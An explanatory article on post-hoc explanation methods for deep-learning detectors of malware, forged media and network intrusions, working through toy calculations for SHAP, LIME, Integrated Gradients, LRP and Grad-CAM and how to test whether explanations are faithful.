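# Explaining deep-learning detectors of malware, forged media and network intrusions, and testing the explanations

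## What the detectors decide and what an explanation is meant to show

Computer security and media forensics increasingly rely on deep neural networks for classification. Given a file, a recording or a record of network traffic, such a network computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict: malicious or benign, forged or genuine, attack or ordinary traffic. The detector learns from labelled examples and gives no reasons for its verdicts, which it computes using a very large number of numerical weights. Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained detector and one of its verdicts and try to work out which parts of the input led to that verdict. These explanations are hard to check because nobody has a list of the detector's true grounds to compare them with.

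### Three kinds of detector

Malware detectors classify programs and documents. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three approaches. Static analysis examines a file without running it, dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and records its behaviour, and online detection monitors a whole machine while it works. Even static inputs vary widely. For *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt several published systems to compare methods for explaining them. One of these, Drebin+, represents an Android app as thousands of yes-or-no features covering the permissions it requests, the hardware it needs, the suspicious system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Another, Mimicus+, reduces a PDF document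 to 135 features, such as the presence of fonts or JavaScript. A third, DAMD, takes in an app's raw bytecode, the sequence of low-level instructions that the phone executes, which can be half a million instructions long. Other detectors use a control-flow graph, a diagram of which block of instructions can follow which.

Detectors of forged media take input that is closer to what a person sees or hears. An image detector takes pixels, and a video detector takes frames, often cropped to the face. Many speech detectors use a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, though some take the raw waveform. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, distinguishes two uses of speech detectors. Deepfake detection warns a human listener, and anti-spoofing protects an automatic system that checks a speaker's identity, though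 both use largely the same techniques.

Network intrusion detectors classify traffic. Some take sequences of packets as input, with their addresses, protocols, lengths and contents. Others take flow records, which summarise a whole connection in one row of statistics, such as its duration, its average packet size and the control flags that appeared. A variant classifies alerts that a conventional rule-based system has already raised. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort groups of these alerts into important and irrelevant in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*.

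### What counts as an explanation

Warnecke and colleagues give the definition that most of this work uses. For an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and the detector's prediction *f*(*x*), an explanation is a second list of numbers, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), in which each *r*ᵢ measures the relevance of *x*ᵢ to that prediction. Positive numbers count towards the verdict and negative ones against it. An explanation in this form is called an attribution, or a heat map when it is drawn over an image or a spectrogram. *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many entry points of a machine in quick succession. A sensible attribution for that verdict would give the most weight to the high number of connections, their short duration and the low rate of successful logins. Attributions dominate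 the literature, but explanations can also take other forms, such as an if-then rule or the nearest input that would have received the opposite verdict.

A relevance list for one file or one connection is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the detector's behaviour over many inputs, usually by averaging the size of each feature's relevance across a test set. The two can differ for good reason. For one important alert in Tallinn, SHAP, which uses ideas from game theory to divide a score among the features, ranked the internal and external port numbers highly. Over the whole test set, the leading features included how often the same signature had appeared in similar alerts and how many times a day it fired. The global ranking alone would not show an analyst why this alert stood out, and a developer who looked only at this alert would overrate the ports.

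Averaging works less well for images, because the same pixel position shows something different in every picture. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) therefore split an inner layer of a face-forgery detector into 16 recurring visual patterns and measured how strongly each pushed the verdict towards "fake" or "real". For example, a pattern around the mouth pushed it towards "fake", while one on the nose pushed it towards "real".

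All of this is post-hoc explanation, produced after the fact. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. Bhusal and colleagues observe that complex networks often outperform these simpler models on raw data such as system logs, which is largely why security has come to depend on models that need explaining. Manthena and colleagues point out that a transparent model can also grow complex enough to need post-hoc explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people who call their model "inherently interpretable" still have to prove it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language networks weight the words in a text. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

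### Faithful, plausible, useful

People tend to confuse three properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the verdict depended on. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Usefulness is how much better people do their task with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language processing, called it dangerous to confuse the first two. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

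An explanation can look wrong and still be faithful to the detector. Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection*, applied SHAP to a fake-speech detector and found that, for one recording, most of the relevance lay in the stretches where nobody was speaking. They called this unexpected, since one assumes that a fake-speech detector relies on speech. But silence did carry information in the public dataset they used, ASVspoof 2019. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that genuine recordings in that dataset tend to begin and end with longer silences than fake ones. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such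 silence is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the forgery. Müller and colleagues tested different networks from those Ge and colleagues used, so their experiment makes the SHAP attribution credible but does not prove it.

The opposite case, a plausible explanation that is wrong, is more dangerous because examiners have little reason to check it. Many editing tools that fill in part of a photograph pass the whole picture through a network that compresses and reconstructs it, which slightly changes the fine detail everywhere, including in areas nobody edited. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited area and left the fabricated content unchanged. The accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%. For such a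 detector, a heat map that neatly outlined the fabricated area would satisfy almost any examiner but misidentify what the detector had relied on.

Checks of plausibility are nevertheless common, and some researchers offer them as protection against shortcuts. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites heat maps that concentrate on the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face as evidence that its detector attends to real traces of manipulation. Measurements in *RoboFake* (2026) suggest that this may establish little. Two face-forgery detectors placed between 88% and 96% of their heat-map weight inside a central face box for every group of images in the test, from face-swapped people to a humanoid robot. The box covers only 45% of the picture, so the concentration is real, but a map that highlights the face whatever the picture contains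 is poor evidence that the detector is responding to forgery.

Usefulness is different from both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Warnecke and colleagues found the reverse with VulDeePecker, a network that searches source code for security flaws. Removing the pieces of code marked by the better explanation methods lowered the network's score, which suggests that the explanations were faithful. But these methods marked many semicolons, brackets and equality signs, and the researchers concluded that an analyst would struggle to benefit from the marks.

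People can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. In the user survey for *LayLens* (2025), a tool that explains in plain language why an image may be a deepfake, 15 people each examined 10 manipulated images. They preferred the simplified explanations in 65.3% of cases, and 80% of participants felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. A test of the tool's usefulness would count correct verdicts with and without it, and would include genuine images.

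Each question therefore needs its own evidence. Kalakoti and colleagues scored two of them separately. One set of measures compared the attributions with the detector's behaviour, and another compared them with five features that the university's security analysts considered decisive. They call the second "reliability", but agreement with experts measures plausibility. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because researchers cannot observe the detector's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

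### Who asks for explanations

Which of these qualities matters most depends on who is using the explanation. For a developer looking for errors, an implausible explanation may be the most useful, provided it is faithful. Warnecke and colleagues noticed that Drebin+ classified several apps as benign largely because of three features: a touchscreen, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet. Benign and malicious apps share all three, so the researchers attributed the pattern to a quirk of the dataset. Developers also have the detector's weights, so they can use white-box methods, which compute an explanation from those weights. An outside auditor of a commercial product usually has to use black-box methods, which only submit inputs and record the scores.

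Most alerts that reach a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, deserve little attention. At a university in Tallinn, 60 days of alerts in early 2022 involved 4,401 of the university's own machines and 45,339 others. An analyst needs to see quickly why a particular alert might be an exception, so the explanation should be a short list of features relevant to the next step of the investigation.

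A forensic examiner has more time but a heavier burden of justification. Alam and Altiparmak (2026), in *XAI-CF*, a survey of explanation in computer forensics, stress that examiners must justify their findings to judges, lawyers and juries. They also count the accused among the interested parties, partly because someone who learns how a detector works can use that knowledge to evade it. For the examiner, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst outcome, and even a faithful one has limits. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends local attributions as supporting material for a forensic report, but warns that they describe a statistical relationship between features and predictions. They do not identify causes and cannot prove that a suspect acted with malicious intent.

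### Why these inputs are harder to explain than photographs

Many explanation methods were first developed on photographs of everyday objects. If a network labels a picture "dog", the relevant pixels usually form a patch that anyone can recognise, and blurring the patch still leaves a picture. In security data, the relevant features are harder to recognise, and altering them may not leave a valid input.

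Malware and intrusion detectors often use features that are discrete and depend on one another. An app either requests a permission or does not, and a value halfway between has no meaning. Network flow records obey arithmetic and protocol rules, and *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) sets these out formally. A maximum cannot be smaller than the mean, a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum, and TCP flags must be zero in traffic that does not use TCP. Explanation methods that test a detector on changed copies of the input easily break these rules, and so measure its response to traffic that could never occur. This can corrupt the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two detectors can agree on every record that follows the rules and still receive different explanations,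 because they differ on an impossible one.

Traces of forgery may be invisible and have no specific location. In the experiments of Nebioglu and colleagues, the decisive signal covered the entire frame, and the compression step alone accounted for 97% of the change in the unedited background. For audio, *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection* (2022) similarly reports SHAP values scattered across the full spectrogram of an utterance, which made it difficult to pick out by eye the moments or frequencies that mattered most. Heat maps suit evidence with a specific location, but Vanian and colleagues complain that in practice the maps for deepfake detectors often just cover the whole face.

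Benign verdicts are hard to explain because no single feature marks an input as harmless or genuine. A few features can make an app malicious, but many different features can indicate that it is benign. Deleting the suspicious features from a malicious app therefore tends to flip the verdict, while deleting features from a benign app usually doesn't. Black-box explanation methods that learn from such flips then have few or none to use. Warnecke and colleagues set the minimum for a meaningful explanation at roughly 5% of perturbations producing the opposite verdict, and only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data reached it. For one benign app below that minimum, SHAP returned a list of zeros. The problem also matters for speech deepfakes because, as King points out, every detector will label some genuine recordings as fake, and a speaker who contests such a label has to argue that the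 recording is authentic.

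## Choosing an explanation method and computing it

Explanation methods can disagree even about a detector small enough to work out by hand. Consider a toy Android detector with three yes-or-no features: *s*, the app sends text messages (SMS); *p*, it reads the phone's ID; and *l*, it has a launcher icon. Its score for maliciousness is

*f* = 0.05 + 0.20*s* + 0.10*p* + 0.60*sp* − 0.05*l*

The numbers are only illustrative, but the features resemble those of Drebin+, where Warnecke and colleagues found that permission to send SMS and permission to read the phone's state consistently counted towards "malicious". Three features allow eight different apps:

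| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| *l* | 0.00 |
| *p* | 0.15 |
| *s* | 0.25 |
| *p*, *l* | 0.10 |
| *s*, *l* | 0.20 |
| *s*, *p* | 0.95 |
| *s*, *p*, *l* | 0.90 |

The app to explain has all three features and scores 0.90. An app with none of them scores 0.05, so an explanation that uses that app as its baseline has to account for a difference of 0.85. Most of this difference comes from the 0.60 that the detector adds only when an app both sends SMS and reads the phone's ID. On this detector, the methods differ mainly in how they divide that 0.60 between the two features.

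### Removing parts of the input

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one part of the input at a time and records how far the score falls. It needs no access to the weights. Removing *s* lowers the toy score from 0.90 to 0.10, a fall of 0.80. Removing *p* lowers it to 0.20, a fall of 0.70. Removing *l* raises it to 0.95, so *l* gets −0.05. These values add up to 1.45 instead of 0.85 because removing either *s* or *p* eliminates the joint 0.60, so occlusion counts it twice. Each value is correct for a single removal, but the values can't be read as shares of the verdict. Occlusion also undercounts redundant features. If either *s* or *p* were enough for a score of 0.90, removing one of them would change nothing and both would get zero.

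For images, the usual procedure is to slide a patch across the picture and record how the classifier's score changes, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A large patch locates the evidence only roughly, while a small one may leave so much evidence visible that the score hardly changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes 441 runs of the network if the patch stays inside the frame.

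Petsiuk and colleagues warn that filling a removed region with a plain colour can create false evidence through the sharp edges, whereas a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small blurred region. The risk of false evidence is probably greater with a forgery detector, since a grey square pasted into a photograph is itself a manipulation.

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image *I* by *N* random masks *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ, which dim some areas and leave others visible, and runs the detector on each result. The value for a pixel λ is the average of the scores, weighted by how visible that pixel was:

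*S*(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[*M*] · *N*)) × Σᵢ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(λ)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[*M*] is the average visibility. To make a mask, the researchers switched the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarged the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture, and cropped it at a random position. Smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, and the coarse grid limits the number of possible masks. They still needed 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy. Each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, which also limits the detail.

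RISE values are easy to misread. In the toy example, the average score is 0.575 for the four apps that keep *s*, 0.525 for those that keep *p*, and 0.30 for those that keep *l*, the launcher icon. The icon therefore gets a positive value although it lowers the score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that a RISE value is the mean prediction while a pixel is present, not that pixel's contribution. The baseline for comparison is the average over all eight apps, 0.325, and the icon's value is slightly below it.

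### Shapley values

SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which avoid double counting by averaging each feature's effect on the score over every order in which the features can be added. If *s* is added to the toy app before *p*, it raises the score by 0.20. If it is added after *p*, it also completes the pair and raises the score by 0.80. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the value of *s* is (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50. Similarly, the value of *p* is (0.10 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.40. The icon changes the score by −0.05 in every order. The three values sum to 0.85, and averaging splits the joint 0.60 equally between *s* and *p*.

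The general formula for feature *i* among *n* features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The numbers and the starting value sum to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model increases its contribution. This uniqueness is the usual argument for SHAP, but it holds only after someone has defined *v*(*S*). A detector always expects a full input, so scoring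 an input with only the features in *S* present requires a rule for filling in the others. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compared several rules and found that they give very different results.

One rule takes the missing values from a single reference input, which was the empty app in the toy calculation. If the reference is instead an ordinary app that has an icon and reads the phone's ID, the reference scores 0.10. Then *s* receives 0.80 while *p* and *l* receive nothing, because the two apps differ only in *s*. A second rule averages over a background set of references. If all the background apps have an icon, none sends SMS and half read the phone's ID, *s* receives 0.65 and *p* receives 0.20. All these answers are correct, but they differ because they compare the app with different references.

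A third rule, the conditional version, averages the score over the real inputs that share the known feature values. This avoids unrealistic combinations but can credit features that the detector ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten patient features, and the conditional version gave non-zero values to the seven features it did not use. They also point out that if none of an input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, every feature gets the same credit, whatever the model does. This is a real possibility for continuous measurements such as the duration of a network connection.

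Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, worked out the consequences for Windows programs. Packing a program, for instance, changes its byte statistics, strings and section data together. They proved that if *m* features carry the same information and the detector uses only one, the conditional version gives each of them 1/*m* of the credit. When they added redundant features to a malware dataset, the features that the detectors used lost close to the amount of credit this formula predicts, while the detectors' performance stayed the same. These detectors were ensembles of decision trees, but the proof applies to any model.

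The background version combines features from different files. Mohseni and colleagues proved that when feature groups depend on one another, these mixtures do not follow the distribution of real files. This can distort the values, as impossible network records can. The background version is still better for finding out what a verdict depended on, because it never assigns a nonzero value to a feature that the detector does not use. But its results need a check on whether the mixtures were possible, which protocol-aware variants attempt for network traffic.

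Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The toy example has 2³ = 8 variants, whereas Mimicus+, the PDF detector, has 135 features and therefore 2¹³⁵ variants, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰. Practical versions score only a sample of the variants. The most common version, KernelSHAP, builds on an earlier method called LIME.

### Fitting a simple model: LIME and KernelSHAP

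Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a verdict by fitting a simple surrogate model to the detector in the neighbourhood of one input. Their method, LIME, first describes the input as a list of units that can be present or absent, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). It switches off random selections of units, scores each perturbation with the detector, and fits a linear model *g* by minimising

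Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *z* is a perturbation, *z*′ lists which units are present and absent in it, and *D* measures its distance from the original input *x*. The weight π is larger for closer perturbations, and the width σ determines how quickly it falls with distance. A cap on the number of units keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution.

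The width σ can change the attributions considerably, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose all eight toy apps enter the fit once, with *D*² equal to the number of missing features. A very large σ gives 0.50 for *s* and 0.40 for *p*, the same as the Shapley values. With σ = 1 the result is 0.64 and 0.54, and as σ shrinks towards zero it approaches 0.80 and 0.70, the occlusion result. The surrogate may also fail to reproduce the detector's score. At a very large σ, it predicts 0.75 for the app that the detector scores at 0.90.

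KernelSHAP keeps the regression but replaces the weights. For a perturbation with *k* of *n* features present, the weight is

π = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty input and the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the detector exactly at both. In the toy, the other six apps each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns exactly 0.50, 0.40 and −0.05. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe: choose a type of simple model, a way of perturbing the input and a measure of error, then fit. Seen this way, LIME and KernelSHAP differ because they fit the same kind of model to differently weighted samples. LEMNA, a relative designed for security, fits a mixture of several linear models.

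LIME and KernelSHAP treat the detector as a black box and assume that a linear model with separate units can describe its behaviour. Lundberg and Lee's version of KernelSHAP also assumes that features are independent when it fills in missing ones. Both methods normally use random samples, so repeated runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

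LIME's running time depends on the detector and the number of perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a tree-based text classifier with 5,000 perturbations, but about 10 minutes to explain each prediction of a large image network. Hardware has improved since 2016, but LIME still has to run the detector on every perturbation.

The choice of units can also make an explanation impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No selection of superpixels can show that the tone of the whole picture mattered. The same problem arises with the detectors of edited photographs described earlier, which responded to a faint trace across the entire frame, although LIME would still return a list of superpixels for them.

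### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Anyone with the detector's weights can calculate how the score responds to each feature without removing any. The gradient ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* is the rate at which the score changes as feature *i* changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to map important pixels, on the reasoning that close to a given image, even a complicated network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradients as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients, so few methods need less computation.

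For the toy, ∂*f*/∂*s* = 0.20 + 0.60*p*, which is 0.80 for an app with *p* = 1. The gradient is 0.70 for *p* and −0.05 for *l*. These values match occlusion because the toy score changes along a straight line when only one feature changes. The scores of real networks follow curves, and many level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. If *x* counted messages to premium numbers, an app that sent two would get the maximum score, but the gradient there would be zero, so the messages would look irrelevant even though they were the only evidence.

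Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps show the size of each gradient without its sign, so they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value and keeping the sign makes that distinction, and *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) includes this variant among its methods. Simonyan and colleagues also took gradients of the raw class score instead of the probability computed from it, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall.

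Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along the whole way from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the toy example, the path from the empty app to the full one raises all three features together from 0 to 1, with α as their shared value. The gradient for *s* is 0.20 + 0.60α, which averages 0.50 over the path. The gradient for *p* is 0.10 + 0.60α, which averages 0.40, and the gradient for *l* is −0.05 throughout. The attributions always sum to the difference between the two apps' scores, here 0.85, which provides a check on the calculation.

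A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. With 20 steps, Sundararajan and colleagues' formula gives 0.515 for *s*, 0.415 for *p* and a total of 0.88. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding steps until the total is close enough. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps for most of their security detectors and 256 for VulDeePecker.

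Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy because its formula contains only products of different features. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that the two methods match for functions of this kind. For other functions, they may differ. If *s*²*p* replaces *sp* in the toy, all eight apps keep their scores, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The Shapley values also stay the same, since they use only those scores. But Integrated Gradients now gives 0.60 to *s* and 0.30 to *p*, because its path passes through fractional values of *s*, where the two formulas differ. For yes-or-no features, its attributions therefore depend partly on scores for inputs that cannot occur.

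Theory also doesn't decide between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the first input is 1, the second is 3 and the reference for both is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new proofs from different sets of axioms.

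The reference input usually matters more than the number of steps. Any feature that equals its reference value gets zero attribution, because the factor (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) is zero. For example, a toy app sends SMS, reads the phone's ID and hides its launcher icon. The missing icon gets no credit when the reference is the empty app, but +0.05 when the reference is an ordinary app with an icon. For the same reason, maps made with a black reference mostly fail to highlight dark objects, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) found.

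Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and carries no signal. All zeros is the usual choice, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that it does not distinguish a real value of zero from a missing one. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that some features in particle physics can never be zero, and that an angle of zero is a specific direction. In speech, an all-zero waveform is silence, which was a clue to the label in the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, so a detector trained on them may not treat it as neutral.

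*FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging over many references drawn from real data as a way to reduce the dependence on any one of them. For a malware detector, these references could be benign apps. The average is more stable, but it no longer shows how the input compares with one specific reference.

### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs the weights, but it divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score at the output and pass it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit *j* hands its relevance *Rⱼ* to the units *i* that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

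*Rᵢ*←*ⱼ* = (*zᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*

Here *zᵢⱼ* is the activation of unit *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the total input to *j*, including a constant called the bias. Total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, but some is absorbed by the bias and by a small number ε that practitioners add to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero.

The toy formula has no layers, so LRP first needs a network that computes it. One such network computes the product *sp* as *s* − *h*, where the hidden unit *h* = max(0, *s* − *p*) is active only if the app sends SMS without reading the phone's ID. For the app with all three features, *h* is zero. The output unit receives 0.80 from *s*, 0.10 from *p*, −0.05 from *l* and 0.05 from the bias, and these contributions are the relevances. A second network computes the product as *p* − max(0, *p* − *s*). The two networks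 give the same score as each other on every input, but in the second *s* receives 0.20 and *p* receives 0.70, which reverses the ranking of the two suspicious features.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, since two networks that always give the same output should get the same explanation. One could reply that the networks compute the score differently, and that LRP describes the computation. A developer may want that description, but an analyst who asks which behaviour of the app mattered needs an answer that does not depend on how the network computes the score.

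LRP's results also depend on the propagation rule. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that many rules satisfy. One of their rules treats positive and negative contributions separately, with factors α and β that sum to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the launcher icon in the first toy network gets −0.90 instead of −0.05, because it is the only negative contribution and receives the whole negative share. An LRP result therefore means little unless the rule is reported with it. LRP takes a single backward pass and does not require a smooth network. It also needs no explicit reference input, though it implicitly uses zero as one.

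Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, which scan an image or spectrogram for patterns and record in a grid, called a feature map, where each pattern occurs. It therefore cannot explain the toy or Drebin+. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most meaningful but still have a location. For each feature map *Aᵏ*, the method averages the gradient of the class score *y* over all *Z* positions in the grid, and then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

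α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏ*,  heat map = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖAᵏ*)

Suppose a forgery detector has two feature maps, with weights of 0.4 and −0.5 for "fake". Where their activations are 2 and 1, the heat map shows 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Where they are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, which the method replaces with zero. An area that counts strongly towards "genuine" therefore looks the same as an irrelevant one, and an examiner must run the method again for "genuine" to see it.

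Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smoother but adds no detail. An earlier layer can give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in one type of network the maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one class from another.

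### Choosing in order

The choice of method depends first on whether the detector's weights are available. If they are, Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for security detectors. If not, they suggest LIME, which can work even when a product returns only a verdict and no score. They also trained a substitute network on the detector's outputs and applied a white-box method to the substitute. About 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original detector for Drebin+, but only about 55% did for Mimicus+. An auditor who uses a substitute should say that the explanations describe the substitute rather than the original detector.

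The next choice is the neutral input, or reference, which black-box methods also need because they have to replace whatever they remove. For a malware detector, a typical benign app is often a more useful reference than an empty one, because the analyst wants to know what sets this app apart. A forgery detector has no obvious equivalent. A black frame is neither genuine nor forged, so it is worth checking how the detector scores it before using it as a reference. If two defensible references produce different rankings, the analyst should report both.

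The unit should be something a person can inspect, such as a permission, a function in the code, a field in a packet, a region of the face or half a second of speech. With Integrated Gradients, the analyst can add up the values inside each unit afterwards. With LIME or Shapley values, the analyst has to fix the units beforehand. Larger units reduce the computation for these methods, and with ten units an exact Shapley calculation needs only 1,024 variants. Grouping can also remove a disagreement between methods. In the toy example, occlusion and Shapley values disagree about how to divide the joint effect of *s* and *p*. If the two form one unit, "sends SMS and reads the phone's ID", the effect no longer has to be divided, and both methods give the unit 0.90 and the icon −0.05.

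Explanation methods also differ in how long they take per case. On an ordinary server processor, Warnecke and colleagues measured averages of 5 milliseconds per input for gradients, 50 for LRP and 300 for Integrated Gradients. LIME took 210 milliseconds and SHAP 4.8 seconds, excluding the time to create and score the perturbations. A team that handles thousands of alerts a day is therefore better served by a method that needs only a single backward pass or a small number of steps. An examiner with one disputed recording has time for thousands of perturbations, several reference inputs and repeated runs, and can then report which parts of the recording rank near the top in all of them.

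## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the detector

An examiner with several rankings of the same evidence still needs to know whether any of them describes the detector. Most tests remove the highlighted features and check whether the score changes more than when other features are removed, as it should if the highlighted features produced the verdict. Other tests alter the detector's weights and check whether the explanation changes too. Both kinds need a worthless explanation as a baseline, because worthless explanations can score surprisingly well.

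### Removing and restoring features

A removal test takes features away from the top of the ranking downwards and records the detector's score after each step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the idea to heat maps. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

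AOPC = (1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σ*ₖ* [ *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽*ᵏ*⁾) ]

Here *x*⁽*ᵏ*⁾ is the image after *k* replacements, the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *L*, and the final figure is an average over all test images. If a ranking puts the decisive squares first, the score falls early and the area is large.

The toy detector allows only six orders of removal. The app has all three features and starts at 0.90.

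| Order of removal | Scores after one, two and three removals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *p*, *l* | 0.10, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.85 |
| *p*, *s*, *l* | 0.20, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.82 |
| *s*, *l*, *p* | 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 |
| *p*, *l*, *s* | 0.20, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.73 |
| *l*, *s*, *p* | 0.95, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.52 |
| *l*, *p*, *s* | 0.95, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Random (mean of all six) | 0.42, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.70 |

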